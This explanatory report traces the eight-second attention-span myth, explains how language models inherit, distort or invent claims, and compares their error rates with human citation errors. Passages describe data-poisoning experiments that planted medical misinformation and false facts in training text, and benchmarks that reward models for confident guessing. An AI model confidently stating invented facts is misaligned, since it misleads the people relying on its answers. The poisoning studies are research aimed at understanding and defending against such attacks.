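# Language models and the spread of phantom statistics and misattributed claims

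## What phantom statistics and misattributed claims are

A phantom statistic, also called an orphaned statistic, is a number in circulation whose original source nobody can find or whose cited source does not contain it. A misattribution credits a quotation, finding or claim to a person or work that did not originate it. Both were common in journalism, business writing and scholarship long before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These models learn from text that contains many such errors, and they now produce a great deal of new text. This raises the questions of whether models repeat the errors more often than people do and whether they increase the number of copies.

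### The eight-second attention span

A well-known phantom statistic is the claim that the average human attention span has fallen to eight seconds, one second less than a goldfish's. It reached a wide public in May 2015. *You Now Have a Shorter Attention Span Than a Goldfish* (McSpadden, 2015), in Time magazine, reported that "Microsoft found" a drop from 12 seconds in 2000 to eight. Alongside this, it described the company's survey of 2,000 people and its brain recordings from 112 others. Global News' *Canadians' attention spans are shrinking and here's why* reported that the company got the results from questionnaires and game-like tests.

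The document behind these stories is Microsoft Canada's *Attention spans* (2015), a report for advertisers. The company surveyed 2,000 Canadians and recorded the brain activity of 112, but the famous numbers did not come from that work. They appear in a graphic on page 6, in the introduction: 12 seconds for people in 2000, 8 seconds for people in 2013 and 9 seconds for a goldfish. The credit under them reads "Source: Statistic brain". Three pages later, the researchers explain that they split attention into three types because they do not think it comes down to how long people can concentrate. Their survey sorted respondents into three equal groups, low, medium and high, so it produced no average in seconds. Microsoft added to the confusion by giving the figures on its own web page in a sentence that named no source. On 15 May 2015, a day after the Time article, Joyful Public Speaking's *Do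 reporters have shorter attention spans than goldfish?* (2015) quoted that page and pointed out the real source.

Statistic Brain was a commercial website that published collections of figures. For PolicyViz's *The Attention Span Statistic Fallacy*, a writer on data visualisation traced an attention-span figure for 2013 to the site, which listed two sets of sources. The first was a real paper, *Not Quite the Average* by Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues (2008), which recorded how 25 people used the web. It did not study attention spans, and it was published in February 2008, too early to contain a figure for 2013. The second set only named three institutions, the National Center for Biotechnology Information, the US National Library of Medicine and the Associated Press. PolicyViz emailed the library, whose staff replied that they had received similar requests and could not verify the number.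 Statistic Brain did not answer. According to Shotton's *Are we becoming fish-brained?*, the BBC radio programme More or Less, which checks statistics in the news, also could not trace the figure beyond Statistic Brain. Gemma Briggs, a psychologist at the Open University, told the programme that psychologists would not try to measure an average attention span.

The goldfish comparison is older. The undated *Timeline of the goldfish myth* lists a BBC article of February 2002 that gave internet users an attention span of nine seconds, "the same as a goldfish". The article quoted Ted Selker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who denies having told the writer anything about goldfish. By June 2002 a student publication in San Francisco was crediting the nine seconds to "MIT researchers". Statistic Brain's page appeared in February 2012, with a human figure for 2012 credited only to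 the Associated Press. By January 2016 the page gave nearly the same figure, 8.25 seconds, for 2015, according to Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the average attention span of a presentation coach almost as short* (2016). The source of the eight-second figure is still unknown. Some critics have concluded that Statistic Brain made it up, which is possible, but the checks established only that nobody could find any research behind it.

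This number is almost certainly false, at least as a statement about people's capacity to concentrate, although a number without a source can be true. Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span*, a reprint of a Nature feature from May 2026, describes a 2024 analysis of more than 21,000 people in 32 countries who took the same concentration test between 1990 and 2021. Children's scores did not change and adults' scores rose slightly. However, the psychologist Gloria Mark found that the time office workers stayed on one screen task fell from about two and a half minutes in the mid-2000s to about 47 seconds in the early 2020s. Her finding probably makes the phantom number easier to believe.

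Early correction did little to stop the eight-second claim. Stetson University's *Are We No Better Than Goldfish?* (2024) reports that a legal database search found more than a dozen law review or similar articles that accept it. In a September 2021 poll of 2,093 UK adults for the Centre for Attention Studies' *Do we have your attention?* (2022), half thought the claim true and a quarter thought it false. Even people who try to correct the claim get its history wrong. The Centre traced it to Microsoft research, and Edutopia's *Are Student Attention Spans Really Shrinking?* (2026) dismisses the figure as almost certainly meaningless but still treats it as the central claim of the 2015 study. The history has also become harder to check. Siliman's *The Myth of the Shrinking Attention Span* (2025) found that Microsoft has taken the report down, so readers now depend on copies.

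### Names for the errors

A claim's provenance is the path back to the data or text where it began. A phantom statistic is a number whose provenance ends before reaching that source. Some phantom statistics, such as the eight-second attention span, are also what journalists call zombie statistics, which the dictionary site Word Spy defines as false or misleading figures that people keep repeating however often others refute them. But a zombie statistic can have a traceable source. Word Spy's earliest example, from 1996, concerns a figure on drug arrests lost because of search problems, which came from a 1982 government study.

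Time's article is a case of misattribution. The Microsoft report does contain the eight-second figure, so a reader who checks it has to notice the small credit line to see that Microsoft was repeating a figure from another source.

A *quotation error* is a reference to a real source that does not support the claim, whether or not the writer quotes any words. In January 2016 a presentation-advice site stated that *Not Quite the Average* had found the average attention span in 2013 to be eight seconds. The paper contains no such finding and was published in 2008. One sentence can contain several errors. Galloway (2017), in *'Goldfishing'*, credited Microsoft Canada with a figure of 8.25 seconds for 2013. Microsoft's figure for that year was 8, and the 8.25 was Statistic Brain's later number for 2015, so the sentence misreports the source and credits the wrong originator.

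A *citation error* is a mistake in the bibliographic details of a reference, such as a wrong year or a misspelt author. For example, Edutopia's article quotes the Nature feature of May 2026 correctly but dates it to 2025. The wrong date makes the feature harder to find but does not change the claim.

*Secondary quotation* means citing a work that only repeats a claim as if it were the claim's origin. Seth Goldenberg's 2022 book *Radical Curiosity* attributes the eight-second figure to a study by Microsoft researchers, but Joyful Public Speaking's *Shallow research and less curious than hoped* (2022) found that the book's endnote cites Time's article. Goldenberg also wrote about the goldfish's memory, whereas Time had written about its attention. Secondary quotation spreads misattributions because a writer who never opens the original report cannot see which source it credits.

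A *fabricated reference* points to a work that does not exist, such as a court decision that no court issued. The goldfish story contains no fabricated references, because the 2008 paper, the Microsoft report and the National Library of Medicine are all real. This error has become familiar with language models. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions invented citations in legal filings.

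### Answering from memory and answering with retrieval

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text. Given a stretch of that text, the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, so that the actual next word becomes more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can continue almost any text fluently. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions, but it still produces each answer by predicting one word after another.

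This basic procedure does not require a model to record which page a sentence came from or whether the page was right. If thousands of pages put "Microsoft" and "eight seconds" in the same sentence, the model learns to associate them. Corrections of the myth also affect what the model learns, and they contain the same words.

When a model answers from memory, it has only its parameters and the user's question to work from. It may reproduce some passages word for word, but it cannot look anything up. With retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a private collection when the user asks a question, and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then cite a page that exists, and a reader can open that page to check *citation support*, which is whether the page contains the claim it is cited for.

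When a language model uses retrieval, its answer depends on what the search returns. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places a written answer above the search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. A search on attention spans might return the Nature feature, but it might equally return the Time article, which still credited Microsoft with the finding in a version last modified in May 2026. It might also return The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center's *New survey reveals what contributes most to short attention spans*, a video script in which the narrator attributes the eight-second figure to unnamed "studies".

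The wording of a question also matters. "Why has our attention span fallen to eight seconds?" contains a false *embedded premise*, a claim that the user assumes is true. To answer well, a model has to correct that claim even though the user didn't ask whether it was true.

### Inherited, invented and distorted claims

An *inherited error* is a false or unsourced claim that a model repeats from its training data or from text it retrieved. An *invented error* is a false claim or reference that the model made up and that appears in no earlier text. A *distortion* misrepresents the content of a real source. These errors differ in how they arise, which may not be clear from the sentence alone.

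Centre for Inquiry Canada's *The Attention Crisis in the Digital Generation* (July 2025) shows the difficulty. It is labelled as a one-page summary by Copilot and shares its title with an online discussion that the sceptics' organisation held that month. According to the summary, studies show that attention fell "from 12 seconds in 2000 to just 8.25 seconds in 2025", but it names no study. The 8.25 matches Statistic Brain's figure for 2015, so the year seems to have shifted by a decade at some point.

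People had been moving the date forward since 2012, so Copilot may have inherited the sentence from a web page that already gave the figure for 2025. It may instead have retrieved a page that gave 8.25 seconds for 2015 and changed the year while summarising, which would be a distortion. Or it may have written the sentence without retrieving a page, joining a number from its training text to the current year, since sentences about a decline tend to end in the present. That would be an invention if no earlier text contained the combination. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of what Copilot retrieved and a way to search its training text. Outsiders usually have neither, and failing to find an earlier copy on the open web is only weak evidence that none existed.

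The same doubt arises with human writers. Barbara Sahakian, a neuropsychologist at Cambridge, wrote in The Independent's *The average attention span has fallen again. Here's how to improve yours* that Microsoft had reported, from its own data, attention spans of 12 seconds for millennials and eight for gen Z. The report compares the years 2000 and 2013 and gives no figures for generations. Sahakian may have inherited this apparent distortion rather than introduced it. The Copilot summary, which dates from July, also gives millennials about 12 seconds and gen Z six to eight. Clare Hall's *Eight Seconds and Dropping?* (2025), a notice from a Cambridge college, described Sahakian's article as newly published on 3 September, so the generational version was evidently around before her article appeared.

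Inherited, distorted and invented claims contribute to spread in different ways. A model that inherits the eight-second claim adds a copy of an old error. One that distorts a claim produces a new variant, which may then circulate on its own, and one that invents a claim can start a new phantom statistic.

### Error rates and numbers of copies

A model's error rate is the share of its claims on a subject that are wrong or credit the wrong source. A fair comparison is with the rate for people doing the same task, and even scholars misreport some of the sources they cite. The number of copies is how many texts contain an error. *Amplification* is the increase models cause in that number beyond what people alone would have produced.

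A model that makes mistakes less often than a person can still produce many copies of them, because it may write far more. A model could also make frequent mistakes but leave few public copies, because many chatbot answers go to a single reader who never publishes them. Once a mistake enters a web page or a book, later writers can cite it and later models can learn from it or retrieve it.

The effect of a model's error also depends on what the model's text replaces. Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot for a paragraph on attention spans and pastes it into a presentation. If the worker would otherwise have copied the eight-second figure from Time, a wrong answer doesn't increase the number of copies, and a correct one reduces it by one. Errors may also be more alike when they come from a model, because individual writers tend to make different mistakes, while many users of one model can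 receive the same mistake in nearly the same words. The repetition then looks like independent agreement.

Measuring models' contribution by counting copies therefore requires some idea of how many copies would exist without models. Half of the UK adults in the 2021 survey already believed the eight-second claim, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the number of pages that repeat it today is not enough to determine how much models have contributed.

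## Why a language model might repeat, correct or invent a claim

How developers train a language model helps us predict which false claims it will repeat, which it will correct and when it will make something up. Much depends on how often a claim appears in the training text and whether that text includes corrections.

### Learning from repeated claims

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers usually measure its success by the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each passage. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose 100 sentences in the training text begin "The average attention span is" and 80 of them continue with "eight seconds". The loss on these sentences is lowest when the model gives "eight seconds" a probability of 80%, whether or not the claim is true.

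An *imitative falsehood* is an inherited error, a false claim that a model learns because people often write it. A larger model can match its training text more closely, including the errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, considered imitative falsehoods unlikely to disappear just because models get larger.

Debunkings contain the same words as the claim, but a model uses all the earlier text in a passage, so it can learn to continue differently in different contexts. "Eight seconds" is a likely continuation of "Microsoft found that attention spans have fallen to". A correction is the likely continuation of "Is it true that attention spans have fallen to eight seconds?", because people who write that question usually go on to answer no. The model can learn both patterns without determining whether the claim is true. It should therefore repeat the claim more often when asked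 to write the opening of a marketing talk than when asked directly whether the claim is true.

Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, which changes this balance. In a common method, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods reduce some errors that models pick up from their training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This probably works best for claims already widely known to be false. A rater who has never seen a claim refuted has no reason to mark it down, and half of the UK adults in the 2021 survey believed the eight-second claim.

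### Errors on facts that rarely appear

A model can also produce falsehoods that appeared in no text. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*, though the term also covers some errors that are not invented.

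Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fresh from pretraining should make errors like this even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof compares generating statements with the simpler task of classifying them as valid or not. Half the statements to be classified are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are drawn at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can be used to classify them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors.

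The judge can go wrong by passing a false statement. The model then gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, so it will write the statement at least that often. The judge can also go wrong by rejecting a true statement. If the model's probabilities are right on average, the probability missing from rejected true statements must have gone elsewhere, and most of it will have gone to errors. Adding up the two cases gives

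error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up only half the mixture. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*: the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and how often such statements actually occur. If a model has never encountered a person's birthday, it has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Its misjudgement rate on such dates is high, and so is the lower limit on its errors.

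Kalai and colleagues use *singletons* to estimate how many questions will be about people missing from the training text. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If the text has 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about celebrities who each appear several times and 200 about people who each appear once, the singleton rate is 20%. An estimator devised by Alan Turing takes that rate as the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. About 20% of birthday questions should therefore be about people missing from the text, and the model should get those wrong.

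In full, the *singleton bound* for a singleton rate *s* and *N* training examples is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger, so the round figure of 20% applies to very large collections. The paper also proves that some calibrated method can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so for large collections the bound is close to the best possible. An earlier version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions from a user or the option of answering "I don't know".

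The result depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text helps to predict them, and each must be worded in only one way. The training text must contain no errors, and its questions must come from the same distribution as the ones users ask. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing these last two conditions would tend to raise the error rate. The bound also assumes calibration, but a model that isn't calibrated can have an error rate below the bound. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor match for the way people write. The bound therefore applies to models after pretraining and does not make errors inevitable in a finished product.

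Many details in reports and papers are like birthdays because they can't be worked out from other text. Nothing else written determines whether a little-known survey had 1,140 respondents or 1,410. Phantom statistics, by contrast, are widely repeated. A model has many examples of the eight-second figure to learn from, so the singleton bound gives no reason to expect a mistake in reproducing it. The proof also assumes that everything in the training text is true, so repeating the figure is not an error under its terms. The explanation for this kind of falsehood has to be that models inherit it from their training text.

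Both explanations can apply to one sentence. A phantom statistic may be common while the details around it are rare or missing. If a user asks which study produced the number, the accurate answer is that nobody has found one, but few pages that repeat the number include that answer. A model may then repeat the familiar figure and invent a study as its source.

Comparing answers from different models can help show whether a false claim was invented or repeated. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, all three gave wrong titles. ChatGPT gave the right university but the year 2002, DeepSeek gave Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 2007. Such varied answers suggest invention. If separate models all give the same wrong number, they more likely learned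 it from shared text, although a single model can produce the same invention many times.

### Why models guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance, and developers who choose training methods by these scores will favour guessing. Of ten prominent tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

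If graders deducted a point for each wrong answer, a guess that was very unlikely to be right would lose almost a full point on average, and a model would score better by abstaining whenever it had less than an even chance of being right. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains from guessing when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero.

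This argument about incentives does not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from test scores. But leading models guess at different rates, which suggests that guessing is not simply a fixed property of language models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, with questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false.

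Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting, and the Google models at high.

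The number of wrong answers a model gives depends on its accuracy as well as this rate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42%, which means it answered about 5% of the test wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. With its 50% rate, that score implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

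Google's models used to guess more often. On an earlier version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions, so the scores are hard to compare exactly, but a fall from 88% to 11% is probably too large for the new questions to explain. Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses without making it less accurate.

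The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe has weakened a little. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) gives 5% of the weight in the firm's overall ranking to avoiding hallucinations and another 10% to accuracy on the same test. Developers now gain something in that ranking from a model that abstains, though more from one that knows the answer.

These figures reflect how often models invent claims more than how often they repeat false ones from their training data. A model that repeats a phantom statistic with high confidence is unlikely to abstain, so a model with a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may still repeat the eight-second claim. The firm also removed questions that most models could already answer, so the rates apply to hard questions and not to ordinary conversation.

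### Experiments with false training documents

Researchers can test directly whether a model inherits false claims by adding false documents to its training text and measuring what changes. They can measure the amount of false material as the number of documents that carry a claim, those documents' share of the whole training text, or the proportion of false statements among all statements on the same subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) varies the last of these from 10% to 100%. This proportion is probably the most relevant measure for a phantom statistic, since the web contains both repetitions of the claim and accurate statements on the subject.

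A small amount of false text in a large training collection can affect a model's answers. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the text in The Pile, a widely used training collection, with medical misinformation. This amounts to one word, or piece of a word, in every 100,000. The resulting models were more likely to produce medical errors. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% but scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

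The tiny percentage is easy to misread because it is a share of the entire collection. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues count how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. A few false articles about a rarely mentioned drug could therefore make up much of what a model learns about it, while the same number about blood pressure would be a very small part of the text on that subject. A phantom statistic in a specialised field may need far fewer copies than the eight-second claim to become the main thing a model learns about its subject.

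Experiments find that a model is more likely to accept a false claim when more training documents repeat it, but with diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small Chinese model, on 40 false facts and measured how far the model accepted them as a "belief rate" between 0 and 1. The rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, so the last fivefold increase added only 0.04. The single document may not account for all of the 0.08, since a model may accept some false statements without special training.

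Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that the result also depends on how researchers ask. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When they compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. With half as many statements, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each, although the smallest model's preference for it in those cases had almost disappeared.

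They then used the models' answers in a game. A fixed program laid out eight cards naming cities and asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital was among four of the cards. The program then picked the card that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models that had seen true statements. A falsehood that dominates a model's direct answers may therefore have much less influence when a task uses the same fact indirectly. Further training on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not all the choices in the game, so a falsehood may still affect a model that answers correctly when asked directly.

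Tian and Rizoiu also used a real claim that involves a number. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales announced legal action against 183 people over fires, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting them. Facebook posts distorted this into 183 arrested arsonists. The researchers trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then made 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings, and repeated the whole procedure three times for each kind of text.

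Fifteen of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts presented arrests for arson as fact, compared with 3 from models trained on the corrected posts and 1 from models trained on the neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were responses to requests that never mentioned arson. The claim was most common in public briefings, where it appeared in seven of nine. The answers often left out the number 183 but kept the story of arrested arsonists, so a search for the number alone would miss many of these errors. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording produced the story even when the training text gave the correct count of 24.

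The corrected posts did little to spread the falsehood, which is some evidence against the worry that debunkings teach models the claims they refute. But each model was given either false posts or corrected ones, while the web contains both. The experiment therefore does not show how many corrections it takes to offset a given number of repetitions. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers after the false posts.

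In both 2026 studies, the models were trained on the false documents in a concentrated batch, after they had already learned from a much larger collection. The same documents scattered through that collection might have had a different effect. The experiments are good evidence that repetition in training text can cause a model to repeat a falsehood, but they cannot establish how many web pages would have to contain an ordinary phantom statistic before a model repeated it.

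### Predictions

If this account is right, a model should usually correct a common, widely debunked claim, at least when a user asks directly whether it is true. The eight-second attention span is now such a claim. The model should fail more often when the user's request assumes the claim is true, or when the user wants a kind of text, such as a sales presentation, in which people normally repeat the claim without question. If models accepted famous myths as often as obscure ones when asked about them directly, debunkings and post-training would have less effect than this account implies.

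Language models should be more likely to repeat a false claim if people often repeat it and hardly ever debunk it. The training text contains no competing answer, and the people who rate a model's replies are unlikely to know that the claim is wrong. Examples include an unsourced market figure that circulates only within one industry, or a meaningless technical phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy". Different models should give the same wrong number or wording, because they learned from overlapping text. A model's caution about guessing should make little difference to whether it repeats such claims.

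Models should most often invent details that the training text rarely or never gives, such as the sample size of an obscure survey or the year of a little-read paper. These errors should vary between models and between attempts, and be much rarer in a model that readily declines to answer, like Gemini 4 Argon, than in one that often guesses, like GPT-6.2 Astra.

A question about the origin of a phantom statistic combines these conditions. If many pages credit the number to one well-known organisation, as they credit the attention-span figure to Microsoft, models will probably repeat the misattribution. If the pages name no source, models will probably give the same number but credit it to different sources.

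## How often scholars misreport the sources they cite

Comparing how often language models and people misreport sources requires knowing how often people do it. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers since 1985 have repeatedly checked whether the sources cited in journal articles support the claims. Almost all of those articles appeared before chatbots were in wide use.

### Error rates in medical journals

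Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 audits of quotation accuracy from 14 countries. The audits covered 32,074 quotations, meaning places where an article cites a source for a claim. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

Auditors usually separate major errors from minor ones. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. For example, one article in the first audit, by De Lacey and colleagues in 1985, stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but its sources did not mention the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong without changing the main point. Another article in the same audit referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

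*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives more examples. One article made a major error by citing a paper as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of oesophageal cancer, when the paper was about treatment and did not discuss causes. Another article reported no link between vitamin A in the blood and cancer, citing a study that had looked only at breast cancer. Auditors classed this overgeneralisation as minor, though it could matter to a reader interested in lung cancer.

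Baethge and Jergas put major errors at 8.0% of quotations, minor errors at 7.8% and secondary quotations at 5.3%. These add up to more than the overall rate of 16.9% because each is an average over a different set of audits. Many auditors count secondary quotations as errors because a reader who opens the cited review finds only another reference and because the researchers who produced the data get no credit.

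Error rates differed widely between audits. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which another similar audit's result would be expected to fall, runs from 5% to 46%, so one audit of one specialty is a poor guide to scholars in general. Journals with higher impact factors had only slightly lower error rates.

Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate across the audited articles, which appeared between 1984 and 2022, although editors and researchers had published plenty of advice on the problem. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the article's message, 74% to be of intermediate importance and 5% to be negligible.

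### Counting references or counting quotations

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers estimated from 28 audits that 25.4% of quotations were wrong (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). The fall to 16.9% comes almost entirely from a change in the denominator rather than from better scholarship.

Articles often cite the same reference, meaning one entry in the list at the end, for several claims, and each of those claims is a separate quotation. Audits that counted both references and quotations found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. Many other audits divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references, which makes the error rate look higher. If an article has 100 references and 156 quotations, 26 of them wrong, this method gives an error rate of 26% instead of about 17%.

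For their 2025 estimate, Baethge and Jergas had to correct 22 audits that reported how many references they checked but not how many quotations. They estimated the number of quotations in each audit using the average of 1.56 quotations per reference. When they applied the same correction to the 28 older audits, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

Mogull had already made a similar correction. Fifteen audits had found 804 errors among 3,337 references, or 24.1 errors per 100 references. Mogull estimated that those references accounted for 5,535 quotations, which lowered the rate to 14.5 errors per 100 quotations. This rate excludes secondary quotations, which Mogull counted separately at 10.4%. About 65% of the remaining errors were major.

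The correction may go too far because it assumes that auditors checked every quotation of each reference, while some recorded only one result per reference. One audit in Mogull's review checked only the first quotation of each reference, so the number of references was already the right denominator. Others recorded only the worst error for each reference, so they may have left out other errors in quotations of the same source.

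The 2025 analysis also appears to have overcorrected. The 22 corrected audits averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the 24 that needed no correction. Without the correction, the 22 would have averaged about 20%, close to the other group. In the 2015 analysis, the six audits that had counted quotations gave 21.8%, with a wide confidence interval (10.5% to 40.0%). Baethge and Jergas call their approach conservative, and the true rate in medical articles could be nearer one in five than one in six.

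Any comparison between scholars and language models has to use the same unit. A test that checks each cited sentence in a chatbot's answer counts quotations, so 25.4% is the wrong human figure to compare it with.

### Authors' judgements of how others cite them

Another way to measure errors is to ask cited researchers. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) collected 765,380 citations from articles that five open-access publishers released between 2018 and 2020. They removed self-citations and selected from the rest at random. In 2022 they emailed 127,928 authors, showing each a paragraph that cited their work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate.

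The result is close to the 16.9% from medical audits, but partly by coincidence, because "appropriate" is a vaguer standard than whether a source supports a claim. When asked whether their article supported the statement that cited it, 62.4% of the authors said that it fully did, 29.5% that it partly did, 6.5% that it was unrelated and 1.6% that it contradicted the statement. Unrelated and contradictory citations together make up 8.1%, almost the same as the rate of major citation errors in medicine.

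About a quarter of authors thought the citation oversimplified their article, but 43.7% of those still considered it appropriate. Wakeling and colleagues suggest that differences in strictness may explain much of the variation between earlier audits.

The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, technology and applied sciences. These differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.185), which is some reason to think the medical results apply more widely. But about four-fifths of respondents worked in the health or life sciences. Only 98 were in the engineering group and 156 in the social sciences and humanities, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

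Only about 2% of the invited authors replied, probably in part because spam filters caught many of the emails. Authors who were annoyed at being misquoted may have been more likely to answer, which would make the rate too high.

The survey also helps explain why errors stay in print. Of the respondents, 46.4% had seen inappropriate citations of their work and done nothing about them, while 11.3% had ever taken action. Several said that editors or authors had ignored their complaints. Others said that researchers have little reason to object, since even a wrong citation raises the citation counts institutions use to judge their work.

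### Papers that most people misquote

Errors can be far more common for a particular source. Wakeling and colleagues describe a study by Stang and colleagues (2018) that examined how systematic reviews cited a commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging the quality of observational studies. The commentary criticised the scale, but 98% of the indirect quotations presented it as supporting the scale's use. Stang and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of reviewers who cited the commentary had not read it.

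Glenton and Carlsen (2019) examined 205 articles that cited their own paper on the size of focus group studies. That paper described what other researchers did, but 50.7% of the citing articles treated this as a recommendation.

These rates are poor evidence about scholarship in general, because researchers often choose a paper for this kind of study after noticing that people misquote it. For this reason, Baethge and Jergas left out studies of single papers. Error rates are much lower for other highly cited work. Pavlovic and colleagues (2021) checked 7,438 citations of 27 papers that members of their team had written, and found errors in 9.2%.

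The extreme cases still matter for phantom statistics, because they show that nearly all writers can misreport a particular source even when the average error rate is only one in six. If 98% of writers make the same mistake about a document, they probably did not all misread it independently.

### Copied references

In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) used misprints in citations to estimate how often scientists copy references from other papers. If many articles contain the same wrong page number, their authors probably copied it.

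Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had 4,301 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Each of the 45 misprints started with one article, so the other 151 were copies, and a typical misprint was copied about 3.4 times. Someone who copies a reference without checking it can't tell whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should have been copied about as often. For every reference that came from the original paper, there would then be about 3.4 copies. If *T* is the total number of misprinted references and *D* the number of different misprints, the share of references that came from the original is

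*R* = 1 / (1 + (*T* − *D*)/*D*) = *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

A version that allows for new misprints during copying gives 22%. Across twelve famous physics papers, the estimates ranged from 11% to 58%. Simulations using a single rate for all twelve gave a median of 18%, with a 95% probability that the true figure was below 34%. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that scientists copy about 70% to 90% of their citations.

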